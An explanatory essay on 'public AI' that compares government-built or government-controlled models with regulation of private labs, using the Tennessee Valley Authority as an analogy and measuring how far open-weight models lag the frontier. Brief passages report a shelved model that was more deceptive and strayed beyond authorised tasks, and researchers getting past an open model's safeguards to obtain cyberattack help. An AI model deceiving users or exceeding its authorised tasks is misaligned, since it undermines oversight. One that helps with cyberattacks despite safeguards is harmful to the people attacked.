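# Public AI: Can Governments Keep Power over Advanced AI in Public Hands by Building or Controlling the Models?

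## What counts as public AI?

Public AI is the idea that governments or other public bodies should build, own or direct advanced AI models, so that people answerable to the public make the important decisions about them. Private companies now make most of those decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of others build nearly all the frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies choose what the models learn from, how they answer, who may use them and at what price. Supporters of public AI compare it with roads, power grids and public broadcasters, which many societies chose not to leave wholly to the market. Several governments, including Switzerland's and Singapore's, have already funded their own models.

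Whether a government that builds or controls AI models gains real power over AI depends on which decisions it gets to make. The term "public AI" doesn't specify those decisions, and people who use it disagree about what it covers. Their disagreements are easier to follow with a rough idea of how a model is made.

### How developers make and run a model

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, developers start with random weights and a huge body of text cut into word fragments, called tokens. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens,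 the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of what looks like reasoning. Pretraining takes thousands of graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once) weeks or months, as Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) describe in *If open source is to win, it must go public*.

Training compute, the usual measure of this effort, is the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations per parameter per token:

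training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ training operations.

A newly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well reply to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have people or another model score its replies, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scorers need a standard, which in one method, constitutional AI, is a written list of principles. Whoever writes that list has a large say in what the model will refuse and how it handles contested subjects.

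Inference means running the finished model to answer users' requests. Every answer takes up time on expensive chips, so most people reach a model through a company's app or through an API, a connection that lets other software send it requests. The operator can add hidden instructions, filters and usage limits. In principle, anyone who holds the weights can run and modify the model. But Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert" because a file of numbers does nothing until somebody supplies chips, an interface, maintenance and usually more post-training.

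Some developers keep their weights private. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and a fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods.

### Where someone can exert control

| Point of control | What its holder decides |
|---|---|
| Objectives | What the model is for, and what counts as doing it well |
| Data | Which texts and languages go into training, and whose objections count |
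| Post-training | How the model answers, what it refuses, whose principles it follows |
| Access | Who may use the model, at what price and on what conditions |
| Release | Whether outsiders get the weights, and under which licence |
| Shutdown | Whether the service keeps running, and when a model retires |
| Revenue | Who receives the money, and so which uses pay for the next model |

Different parties can control the items in different rows of this table. Sanders and Schneier report that the earliest versions of Singapore's SEA-LION models were trained from scratch on permissively licensed text, but the fourth largely reworks open-weight models from Google and Alibaba. The Singaporean team therefore controls the later training but not the original data, which the two companies do not disclose. Other developers have focused on the principles a model follows. *Thomson* (2026) describes a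 model whose makers took its constitution from an open project that the public can contribute to, rather than from a commercial lab, on the grounds that a company can change its private value system whenever it likes.

Release differs from the other approaches because it cannot be undone. Once others have copied the weights, the developer cannot decide who uses the model or switch it off. A licence leaves the developer some legal leverage. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama models is explicitly revocable, Tan and colleagues note, though revoking it would not delete existing copies.

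A government can receive revenue from AI without controlling how it is built or used. In June 2026, Sanders and Schneier (2026) responded in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* to a US senator's plan for a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, that would hold stock in AI companies. They did not oppose the plan outright but thought there were better ways to reach the same goals. Such a fund could collect a share of the profits while the companies kept choosing the data, the principles and the customers, unless its shares carried enough votes to intervene.

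### Where the term came from

The idea of public AI is a little older than the phrase. In a 2019 New York Times article, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and two co-authors called for a public research consortium on AI. The phrase seems to date from June 2023, when the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published *Build AI by the People, for the People*. The Public AI Network (2024), a group of academics, technologists and policy specialists, credits the phrase to them.

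Schneier and Sanders wanted the US government to fund and direct a programme to develop widely reusable models, guided by experts inside federal agencies. A single competitive training run then cost more than $100 million, which a government could afford, and the state would not need to own chip factories or data centres. They rejected the cheaper option of buying or licensing models from large technology companies, because a buyer cannot see in detail how a model is trained or control the training. They conceded that public models might be worse and arrive more slowly, but thought broader access justified these drawbacks.

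Later that year, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) turned the proposal into a definition in *An Alternative to Regulation*. They defined public AI as publicly accessible AI models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. The definition covered several possible institutions, including a national AI agency similar to a health service, and a public option, meaning a service that government offers alongside private ones to give people an alternative and firms a standard to beat.

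The Public AI Network's white paper of August 2024 defined public AI by three features. Public access means that everyone can use essential capabilities free or at cost. Public accountability means that the public has "ultimate control" over development. The third feature, permanent public goods, is a response to the history of online platforms, where companies offered near-free access to what looked like public spaces, users contributed years of unpaid work, and the owners then restricted access to earn a return. Public ownership would prevent that, but the network thought it might not be feasible everywhere and also allowed for philanthropic funding, or for companies in which a representative public assembly makes the decisions instead of shareholders.

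The white paper does not apply its own test very strictly. Its chart of existing public models includes Falcon, from a state research institute in Abu Dhabi. No election can remove the government there, so it is hard to see how the public has ultimate control of the model.

A month later came the definition that US policy writers quote most readily, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre. Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, think of AI as a stack of four layers: hardware, cloud computing, data and models, and applications. Public AI, for them, has two parts. Government provides, owns and operates some of the layers itself, and it regulates the private firms in the rest as it has long regulated utilities. They name three tools from that tradition:

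- Structural separation stops the owner of essential infrastructure from also selling the services that depend on it. American law once barred railways from owning the coal companies whose coal they carried, and a similar rule could separate chip makers, cloud providers and model developers.
- Non-discrimination rules oblige a provider to serve all customers on equal terms.
- Limits on foreign ownership keep critical firms in domestic hands.

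### Where the definitions disagree

Schneier has given different answers on whether non-profit models count as public AI. In June 2023, he and Sanders wrote that they were "not a substitute for a public option", since the private interests behind them can change course without asking anyone, as OpenAI did when it effectively abandoned its non-profit origins. By December, he counted models from "academia, or non-profit groups, or government itself" as public AI in his essay *AI and Trust*, quoted in *im not afraid of ai im afraid of ai companies* (Boucher, 2023). Two years later, in the book extract *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders accepted non-profit models as alternatives to corporate ones but called their makers highly vulnerable to corporate influence because of the money they need.

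Other writers also differ on how broadly to define public AI. Tan and colleagues list universities and non-profits among the institutions accountable to the public, and Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, a Harvard primer, include non-profits alongside government. Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* is broader still. Its vision of "public goods, public orientation, and public use" does not depend on who the developer is. At the narrow end, Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, exclude open-source projects without government backing because governments do not direct them.

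The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, is a useful test case for defining public AI. It publishes the data and code behind its OLMo models, which Singapore cannot do for a model built on one from Google or Alibaba. But the institute relies on Google and Nvidia for computing power, and no public body can tell it what to build next. If public AI depends on who can overrule the developer, the narrow reading is better, because it excludes a non-profit that may serve the public but is not under public control.

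People divide differently over whether public AI must be open. *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (2023) calls for public models that are open-source and free of control by large technology companies, because users cannot trust a system whose training and instructions are secret. The essay *Public AI*, which presents a white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (a German foundation) and the think tank Open Future, also expects public projects to release their key components under open licences. Vincent and colleagues are less strict. They observe that the same model with the same weights can be public, private or open-source depending on who runs it and how. A public body might publish summary statistics but withhold the weights, and full transparency could conflict with safety for some models. Sitaraman and Pascal set the question of openness aside.

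The Public AI Network adds the practical complaint that builders who lack public computers have to publish their weights if they want anyone to use the model, and commercial hosts then make money from it while the builders look for their next grant. Openness lets outsiders inspect and reuse a model, but the publisher loses control over access and shutdown. That trade-off is probably good for a modest model, but it may be bad for one that could help someone make dangerous substances, which is one of the misuses Vincent and colleagues worry about. Whether to release a model openly ought to therefore depend on the model, and a definition of public AI that requires openness rules that out.

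Sitaraman has changed his position on whether regulation counts as public AI. His 2024 definition with Pascal includes utility-style rules, but his 2025 paper with Parek excludes regulation because it is distinct from developing AI resources. Vincent and colleagues also separate the two, although they expect that building models would teach public bodies how to regulate them. The 2025 boundary is more useful, because a rule that binds every firm in the industry does not put any particular model under public direction. If such rules counted, a country could claim to have public AI without having a single model. A contract that lets officials decide how a particular model behaves does count.

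Bertelsmann and Open Future avoid some of this disagreement by treating publicness as a matter of degree. Their scale has six levels, from commercial services with some public attributes to public infrastructure at every layer. They expect most projects to keep depending on private companies for chips and computing.

### Ownership, control, public interest and sovereignty

The word "public" often groups together four separate things. State ownership means that a public body owns the model or the company. State control means that the state can decide what a model learns to do, who may use it or whether its weights are released, regardless of who owns it. Schneier and Sanders's 2023 essay describes China's leading technology firms as under this kind of control, private in name but widely understood to be an extension of the state. Soft nationalisation is the process by which a government gains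 control over private AI companies through contracts, security rules, access demands and release decisions, while the owners keep their shares.

Public-interested control requires those in charge to use their power for the public's benefit and to answer to the public, which needs some way to find out what they decided and to overrule or remove them. Neither ownership nor control guarantees this. Schneier and Sanders admit in their book extract that a state could build public AI to oppress its own citizens. They respond that public bodies can become corrupt just as companies can, but voters in a democracy at least have elections.

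A country has sovereign AI if it can keep using the technology without the permission of foreign firms or governments. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides sovereignty into control over data, computing, models and norms, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats it as a range, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. None of this requires public ownership. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) warn that Canada's $2 billion sovereign computing strategy could become a conduit to American technology companies, which remain subject to US law even when their data centres are in Canada. Using Canadian companies instead would solve that problem, but they also work for profit, so the AI would be sovereign but still private.

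Five cases show how far the four can come apart.

- A fully open university model that the state pays for, such as Apertus, is state-owned and has a public purpose. Its scientists deliberately keep political institutions at arm's length, however, and after release the state cannot decide who uses it.
- A chatbot that belongs to a sovereign wealth fund is state-owned, and the state can control it if it wants to. Humain, a state-backed Saudi company with an Arabic chatbot, is close to this type, and the Financial Times' *Should the public sector build its own AI?* reserves the label "fully fledged" public AI for Apertus; Saudi citizens have no vote that could replace those in charge.
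- A private model under a defence contract stays private, and officials control only what the contract spells out. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a contractor could withhold its product over a political disagreement, a danger that sovereignty does not remove, since the contractor may be a domestic firm.
- Nationalisation transfers a company or its assets to the state, and with them every point of control from data to shutdown, but it does not settle whom the new managers answer to. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, accordingly ask for national labs under democratic oversight as well as a change of owner.
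- A private open-weight model on public computers gives an agency control over access, further training and shutdown for its own copy, and *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) reports experiments in which AI public services ran on local machines at modest cost. But users of Llama, as *Trust Issues in AI* points out, have no say in how Meta builds the next version, and if Meta stops publishing its weights the agency keeps an ageing model.

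## Why build public models instead of regulating private ones?

A government that objects to how companies run their models can pass rules for them, which costs far less than training a model of its own. Supporters of public AI therefore have to show what rules would leave undone. Their argument has four premises:

1. A few companies make choices about AI that affect almost everyone.
2. What pays for those companies often differs from what the public needs.
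3. Regulation alone cannot close that gap.
4. A public model would close it, or at least narrow it.

Few supporters of public AI want to drop regulation. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) call for both public models and stronger institutions to govern private ones in *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, an essay for the Brookings Institution. They concede that if strong laws were passed quickly, building public models might no longer be urgent.

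### A few companies decide

*AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites a Stanford University count in which industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Microsoft, Google and Amazon controlled about two thirds of the world cloud computing market when Sanders and colleagues wrote. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) adds that the same firm trains a model, owns the underlying infrastructure and rewrites the rules of access on its own.

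The Stanford figure gives the share of industry as a whole, which could in principle consist of hundreds of rivals, so it doesn't by itself show that a few companies dominate. Chilson (2025), in testimony to the US Congress, called the AI market "vibrant and competitive". Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, asks which layer of the AI stack the supposed oligopoly is in, and why people at AI companies work sixty-hour weeks if they face so little competition. Lockwood works in AI infrastructure, and the critique is a point-by-point reply to Sitaraman and Pascal's national security paper.

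Competition between AI companies is a fair answer to the claim that they already charge monopoly prices, but it mostly affects what customers notice and pay for. A teacher can switch from one chatbot to another without gaining any say in what either company trains on, which Daly calls freedom without influence. A family living beside a new data centre may not be a customer at all. Sanders and colleagues also expect the competition to fade, as it did in ride-hailing, where Uber and Lyft spent a decade undercutting rivals with investors' money and then raised prices. This is only a forecast, but the argument for public models doesn't depend on it, because a handful of companies make the decisions even if they compete hard.

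### Profit and the public interest

Sitaraman and Pascal observe that technology companies have spent billions of dollars working out which videos and advertisements to show people, and far less on improving veterans' benefits, because there is little money in improving them. Lockwood replies that hunger and disease are bad for business, so any company rich enough to build frontier AI has good reason to fight them.

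This reply is mistaken because spending that benefits companies in general may not be profitable for the company that does it. If a company spent $1 billion helping veterans claim what they are owed, most of the gain would go to the veterans, and its competitors would share in any extra spending by those veterans. Markets usually supply too little of what economists call public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Sitaraman and Pascal count AI safety research as a public good.

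Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, built a whole agenda on this kind of undersupply in *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, published on 31 May 2026. According to an AI-written summary on a blog, New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein thinks that policymakers have concentrated on preventing harm and neglected what AI could do for the public. He proposes:

- a frontier-level model under public control
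- subsidised computing for universities and public agencies
- guaranteed purchases of AI solutions to public problems, on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid vaccines
- AI help for people dealing with government services
- new public datasets

Klein points out that AI's success at predicting protein shapes depended on the Protein Data Bank, which governments have funded since the 1970s. This example is a better argument for public data than for a public model, because the best-known predictor, AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind. Only the first item on Klein's list requires the government to have its own model.

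### Did companies restrain themselves in 2026?

A stronger version of the premise is that companies cannot slow down for safety because their rivals would overtake them. Two decisions in late 2026 tested this claim.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, Reuters reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.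 He said no incident had prompted the delay.

So companies can restrain themselves. Sceptics suspect a commercial motive, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, repeats a remark from The Economist that alarmism can make business sense for dominant firms. That may be true in general, but reporting that a company's new model is more deceptive than it should be is unlikely to help sell it.

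The restraint was small, however. OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In December 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each company also chose its own standard and could have dropped it without anyone's permission. Rhodes (2026) writes in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that the companies' leaders say only government can slow them down.

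The two delays are therefore a decent case for binding rules, because the public now has to rely on whoever runs the company. They are a much weaker case for public models, since a government chatbot would not have delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### What rules can and cannot do

In March 2024, Sanders and colleagues saw little prospect of adequate regulation. The companies' promises to protect elections were voluntary and often vague, and only four American jurisdictions had passed laws aimed at AI misinformation in elections. Congress has since received more serious proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican. The bill would require developers to publish safety frameworks and to report on their models, their internal use of them and any incidents, according to the newsletter thezvi (*AI #179 Part 2*).

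Opponents of regulation think it does more harm than the problems it addresses. Chilson calls overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI. In response, Sitaraman and Pascal cite AT&T, the old American telephone monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, was famously inventive while regulators controlled the company's rates and imposed public service duties on it. This is only one company in one era, but it shows that strict rules and invention can coexist.

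A more awkward objection for supporters of public AI is that a legislature that can't pass good rules because of lobbying and delay seems unlikely to pay for a good public model and then leave it alone. Part of the answer is that rules are better at stopping things than at getting them done. It is easier for a law to ban advertisements in a children's tutoring app than to make a company build an excellent tutor for a language with 50,000 speakers. Regulators also depend on the companies for information, and sometimes for their jobs. Franklin Roosevelt complained during the 1932 presidential campaign that American electricity companies had often picked the commissioners who were supposed to supervise them.

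A public model could still be subject to the same politics. Sanders and colleagues write that nobody should uproot essential technology every four to eight years, but they don't say what would stop a new administration from doing it.

### What a public model would add

The Competitive Enterprise Institute predicts in *The government has no business in AI*, a reply to Klein, that a government model would be obsolete before it was finished. Whether officials could recruit the staff and manage the work is a separate, large question. Even if they could, some of the benefits that supporters promise depend less on a public model than others do.

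The most distinctive reason to build public models is probably that they could give the public a say over a model's values. An agency could let citizens help decide whether to train on copyrighted works, who gets access when computing runs short, and on what terms police forces and hospitals may use the model. Sanders and colleagues point to Taiwan, where the digital minister, Audrey Tang, helped set up Alignment Assemblies that asked ordinary people how AI should behave. These assemblies were meant to inform private developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so consultation doesn't require a public model. But a law could require a public agency to follow an assembly's decision, which a company can ignore.

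Governments can develop in-house expertise without building a model for public use. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that officials who build models would be harder for contractors to fool, and they blame outsourcing for failures such as the launch of the US government's health insurance website. Lockwood answers that the Department of Energy already gets world-class supercomputers through partners. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs its Oak Ridge laboratory, and companies such as IBM build the machines. The US government also has some expertise in examining models it does not own. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would handle government reviews of such models. Regulators need people who have trained large models, but those people could learn on a research model that the public never uses.

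A public model could also serve as insurance against being cut off. Sitaraman and Pascal warn about contractors partly because Elon Musk acknowledged in 2023 that he had withheld his company's Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. Lockwood asks when a major technology firm has ever cut off the US government, and doubts that one would, since companies outlast presidents. That is a good question, but it can be sensible to insure against something that has never happened. The fallback would only have to keep essential services going, so it could be well behind the best private models. It would need its own computers, however. The National AI Research Resource, a US pilot that gives researchers access to computing, wouldn't protect against a cutoff by the dominant AI firms because it relies on their contributions.

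The most ambitious hope for public models is that they would allow safety work free of commercial pressure. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that government researchers need their own frontier models to study because companies have reason to release products before testing them properly. If a dangerous superhuman system ever appears, they would prefer that public employees encounter it first, in a closed and classified facility, since the state has long experience guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. But secrecy would make it harder for the public to notice abuse or hold those employees to account. Their paper also presents public AI as a way to stay ahead of China, and a national laboratory in that race would have its own reasons to cut corners.

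A government that sells AI may also regulate its competitors less fairly, or its own model less strictly. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator could hesitate to enforce rules that lower the value of a company in which the state holds shares. A regulator would have less reason to be lenient with a government agency, which has no share price, but a failed inspection would still embarrass the agency's minister.

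### The Tennessee Valley Authority as a yardstick

The remaining benefit is that a public option sets a benchmark for private firms. Sanders and colleagues want that benchmark to cover price, quality and ethical development. This is a form of yardstick competition, in which a regulator or customer judges one supplier by what a comparable supplier achieves, without having to trust the first supplier's account of its own costs.

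Roosevelt's *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (1932) made the political case for public alternatives to regulated private companies. It described electricity companies as monopolies that state commissions were failing to control. Commissions usually let a company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fair return on its capital, so a company could raise its prices by exaggerating its capital. Federal investigators had already found about $520 million of such exaggeration. At a 6 per cent return, for example, customers would have been paying about $31 million a year on money that nobody had invested.

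A public power station would provide an independent measure of what electricity cost to produce. If it could cover its costs at three cents a unit while a nearby private company charged five, voters would have reason to question the difference. Roosevelt saw public ownership as a "birch rod" in the cupboard, for use when scolding failed, and did not want the government to run every utility. In 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that built dams across a poor region of the American South and sold their electricity.

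Critics objected to the accounting. The dams controlled floods and helped shipping as well as producing power, so someone had to decide how much of each dam's cost to charge to electricity. The more the TVA charged to flood control, the cheaper its power looked. Its ousted chairman, Arthur Morgan, accused a fellow director, David Lilienthal, of wanting to do this, which would have made the yardstick a "subterfuge".

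In 1938, TIME published the TVA's formula for dividing the cost of its dams between electricity and their other purposes. Three dams had cost $94.1 million, of which about $24 million was for power alone. The TVA also charged power 40 per cent of the costs shared by all the purposes, which work out at roughly $63.5 million. That brought electricity's portion of the total to 52 per cent. It would have been 25 per cent if the TVA had charged none of the shared costs to power, and 93 per cent if it had charged all of them. No physical fact about a dam determines how much of the shared costs power should bear. TVA wholesale rates were then 60 per cent of private ones, and the magazine concluded that private utilities could undersell the TVA if they were allowed a similar reduction in capital.

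The TVA's rates also leave out the federal taxes and shareholder returns that a private owner would have to include, according to an Economic Policy Institute study of what privatisation would do. TIME reported that Wendell Willkie, head of the largest private utility group in the valley, told Congress that subsidised rates were forcing companies to sell out to the government. Defenders replied that two private distributors sold TVA power at the same low rates as public distributors, a point McMillin makes. That shows that private firms could distribute electricity cheaply, but they were buying it from the subsidised dams.

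The TVA still seems to have done some good. Between 1933 and 1936, electricity use doubled in most of the areas it served, and neighbouring private companies also sold more after cutting their rates, according to Financial History (2022). High prices had been holding down demand, and that was true regardless of how anyone divided the cost of a dam.

Kitchens and Jaworski (2016), in *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, compared public and private prices in more than 15,000 American markets. For typical households, the difference was small in 1935 and negligible by 1940. They suggest that private companies kept prices down because towns could threaten to take over the service. The similar prices fit this birch rod theory but don't prove it, because prices would also be similar if ownership made no difference. Emmons (1993), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and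 the Power of Competition*, gives the theory more support, with statistical evidence that Roosevelt's competitive approach did better than ordinary monopoly regulation.

The TVA's later history is less encouraging. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) recounts that neighbouring utilities did not want the TVA's cheap power to spread, and that in 1959 Congress let it raise its own money on condition that it stayed inside its existing territory. The TVA became a monopoly itself within that "fence". When the town of Bristol, Virginia, switched to a private supplier in the 1990s and cut its costs by about $70 million over seven years, the TVA threatened to sue and tried to poach the town's industrial customers. Its rates are still below those of private utilities in the region, but Welton and colleagues find that Congress, presidents and local communities have lost much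 of their power to steer it.

### A yardstick for AI services

The same accounting problem would arise with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company charges $10 to process a million tokens and a public agency charges $6 for a similar service. The agency spent $600 million training its model and expects to process 200 trillion tokens before retiring it, so training costs $3 per million tokens. But the treasury counts two thirds of that as research spending rather than as a cost of the service, and the agency pays no tax and owes investors nothing.

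| Per million tokens | Agency's price | Agency's full cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and staff | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Training | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| Tax and return on capital | $0.00 | $1.20 |
| Total | $6.00 | $9.20 |
| Gap to the company's $10 | $4.00 | $0.80 |

The company appears to overcharge by $4, but subsidy explains $3.20 of the difference.

Unlike electricity, AI services differ in quality from one provider to another. Suppose each attempt at a task uses a million tokens, and the company's model succeeds 80 per cent of the time while the public one succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A completed task then costs $12.50 from the company, compared with $10 from the agency at the subsidised price and $15.33 at full cost. The public model therefore looks cheaper only with the subsidy.

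Private prices may also mislead. In 2024 Lockwood saw no clear path to profit for the AI industry, and a company subsidized by investors might charge $7 for something that costs it $11. A public provider that charged $9.20 to cover its costs would then look wasteful until the investors stopped funding the company's losses, though customers could at least tell from the public price that the $7 was unlikely to last. To serve as a useful benchmark, a public provider would have to publish its full costs and test results alongside its price.

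### Cheaper tools

Antitrust law tackles concentration directly, by blocking mergers or breaking up companies. It would help most where one supplier dominates a layer, as in advanced chips. But it is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and the case was still unfinished when Sitaraman and Pascal wrote almost four years later. More competition also wouldn't help the veterans, because the additional companies would pursue the same paying customers.

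Liability makes developers pay for the harm their models cause, which gives them a financial reason to make the models safe. It works if a victim can trace the injury to the model and the developer can afford the damages. A patient who got a dangerous dose from a medical chatbot might well win in court. But it would be hard to sue over a slight political slant spread across a hundred million conversations, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

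Mandatory audits would best address the weakness that the 2026 delays exposed. An examiner with legal powers could have checked whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed, and could have stopped the release if it didn't. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report on themselves, which is a start but falls short of an audit. A team of examiners is expensive but costs much less than a frontier training run, and its work would give the government some of the expertise it wants from a public model.

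Governments are also large customers, and they can make disclosure, price limits and continued service conditions of buying. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* favours better procurement and publicly accessible computing for research over telling developers what to do. Contracts with two rival suppliers, plus an open-weight model running on government machines, would remove much of the risk of being cut off, but would give governments little say in the suppliers' next models.

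A government that mainly wants safer products or lower prices should therefore try these tools before training its own model. The case for a public model is much stronger when the public wants to choose the model's data and principles itself, or needs a service that no company can sell at a profit.

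## Does a public model have to be at the frontier?

How good a public model has to be depends largely on whether the capability its task requires stays fixed or rises with the frontier. A tax office that wants its letters in forty languages needs a model that translates well, and it will need the same thing next year. But a government that wants to know what AI could do to its power grid needs a model about as capable as the best one yet built, and the best one changes every few months.

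The five benefits that supporters expect from a public model differ widely in this respect. The lags below are rough judgements.

| Benefit | How far behind the best models it can be | Does the requirement rise over time? |
|---|---|---|
| A public say over data and values | Years for translation and similar tasks, months for a general assistant | Only for the assistant |
| In-house expertise | A year or more | Slowly |
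| Insurance against being cut off | About a year for office work, no lag for cyber defence | Yes, as services come to rely on newer models |
| Safety work free of commercial pressure | Up to a year for known failures, no lag for new dangers | Yes |
| A benchmark for private firms | A few months | Yes |

Citizens gain little from choosing a model's values, for instance through a citizens' assembly, unless people use the model. A tax office picks the software for its own staff, so its model can be years old if the translations are good. Hardware needn't be an obstacle either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less. But a general assistant has to compete with ChatGPT, and few people will keep using it if it is noticeably worse.

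Building expertise depends less on having a frontier model. Engineers face much the same problem in keeping thousands of chips working together whether or not the resulting model is at the frontier. Examiners can also learn from models they had no part in building. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. But a model several years old would teach either group little about current systems.

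A public model kept as a fallback may have to run services that officials designed around a better model. An office that uses AI to summarise letters could probably manage with last year's model, but if it later hands whole cases to AI agents, the older model may not cope. Cyber defence allows no lag, because attackers can use the newest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had similar abilities within about five months. A country outside Anthropic's programme, with only an older public model to fall back on, would have spent those months without the same protection.

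Safety researchers can study known failures, such as a model that deceives its users, on almost any recent model, but discovering a new danger before anyone else requires a frontier model. Sitaraman and Pascal want public employees to be the first to encounter a dangerous superhuman system, and a laboratory six months behind would be about six months late. A public model at the frontier would give officials early knowledge of what such systems can do, but Anthropic would still have decided who got Mythos Preview. Anthropic's caution also had limited effect, because GLM-5.3 came out without comparable protection. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. They have a commercial interest in the comparison, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2,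 would help develop cyberattacks despite its safeguards.

A price benchmark works only if customers would consider switching to it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue, and that investors had begun to worry about the leading companies' margins. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of cyber tasks that both could solve every time. In one pair, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which may not cover the providers' costs, but a public provider would have to explain why it charged more than $0.28 per task.

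### The gap between open and closed models

A government that can accept a lag of a few months may not need to train a model from scratch, because several companies publish the weights of models that are close to the best. Raschka (2026) gives the newest general figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He takes an open-weight model's score on a common index and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

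Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers found the latest date on which the leading model at the time was not clearly better than the day's best open-weight model. To allow for uncertainty, they re-estimated all the scores many times from resampled test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the runs. The average lag rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher. Epoch AI's previous study, which ran to October 2025, had found a lag of three months, so the gap was not steadily narrowing.

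The gap in cyber abilities is somewhat wider. In July 2026 AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. On 8 December AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held, since Kimi K3.1 Pro performed comparably to a model from June.

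These figures probably make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public tests. Developers haven't seen a ministry's own casework, so the ministry should plan on the longer lag.

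Companies also have unreleased models, which no public index can include. Claude Mythos Preview was available only to selected organisations, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release. This hardly matters for office work, since nobody can buy those models. But a government assessing what AI can already do will underestimate it if it looks only at models on sale.

### Adapting somebody else's weights

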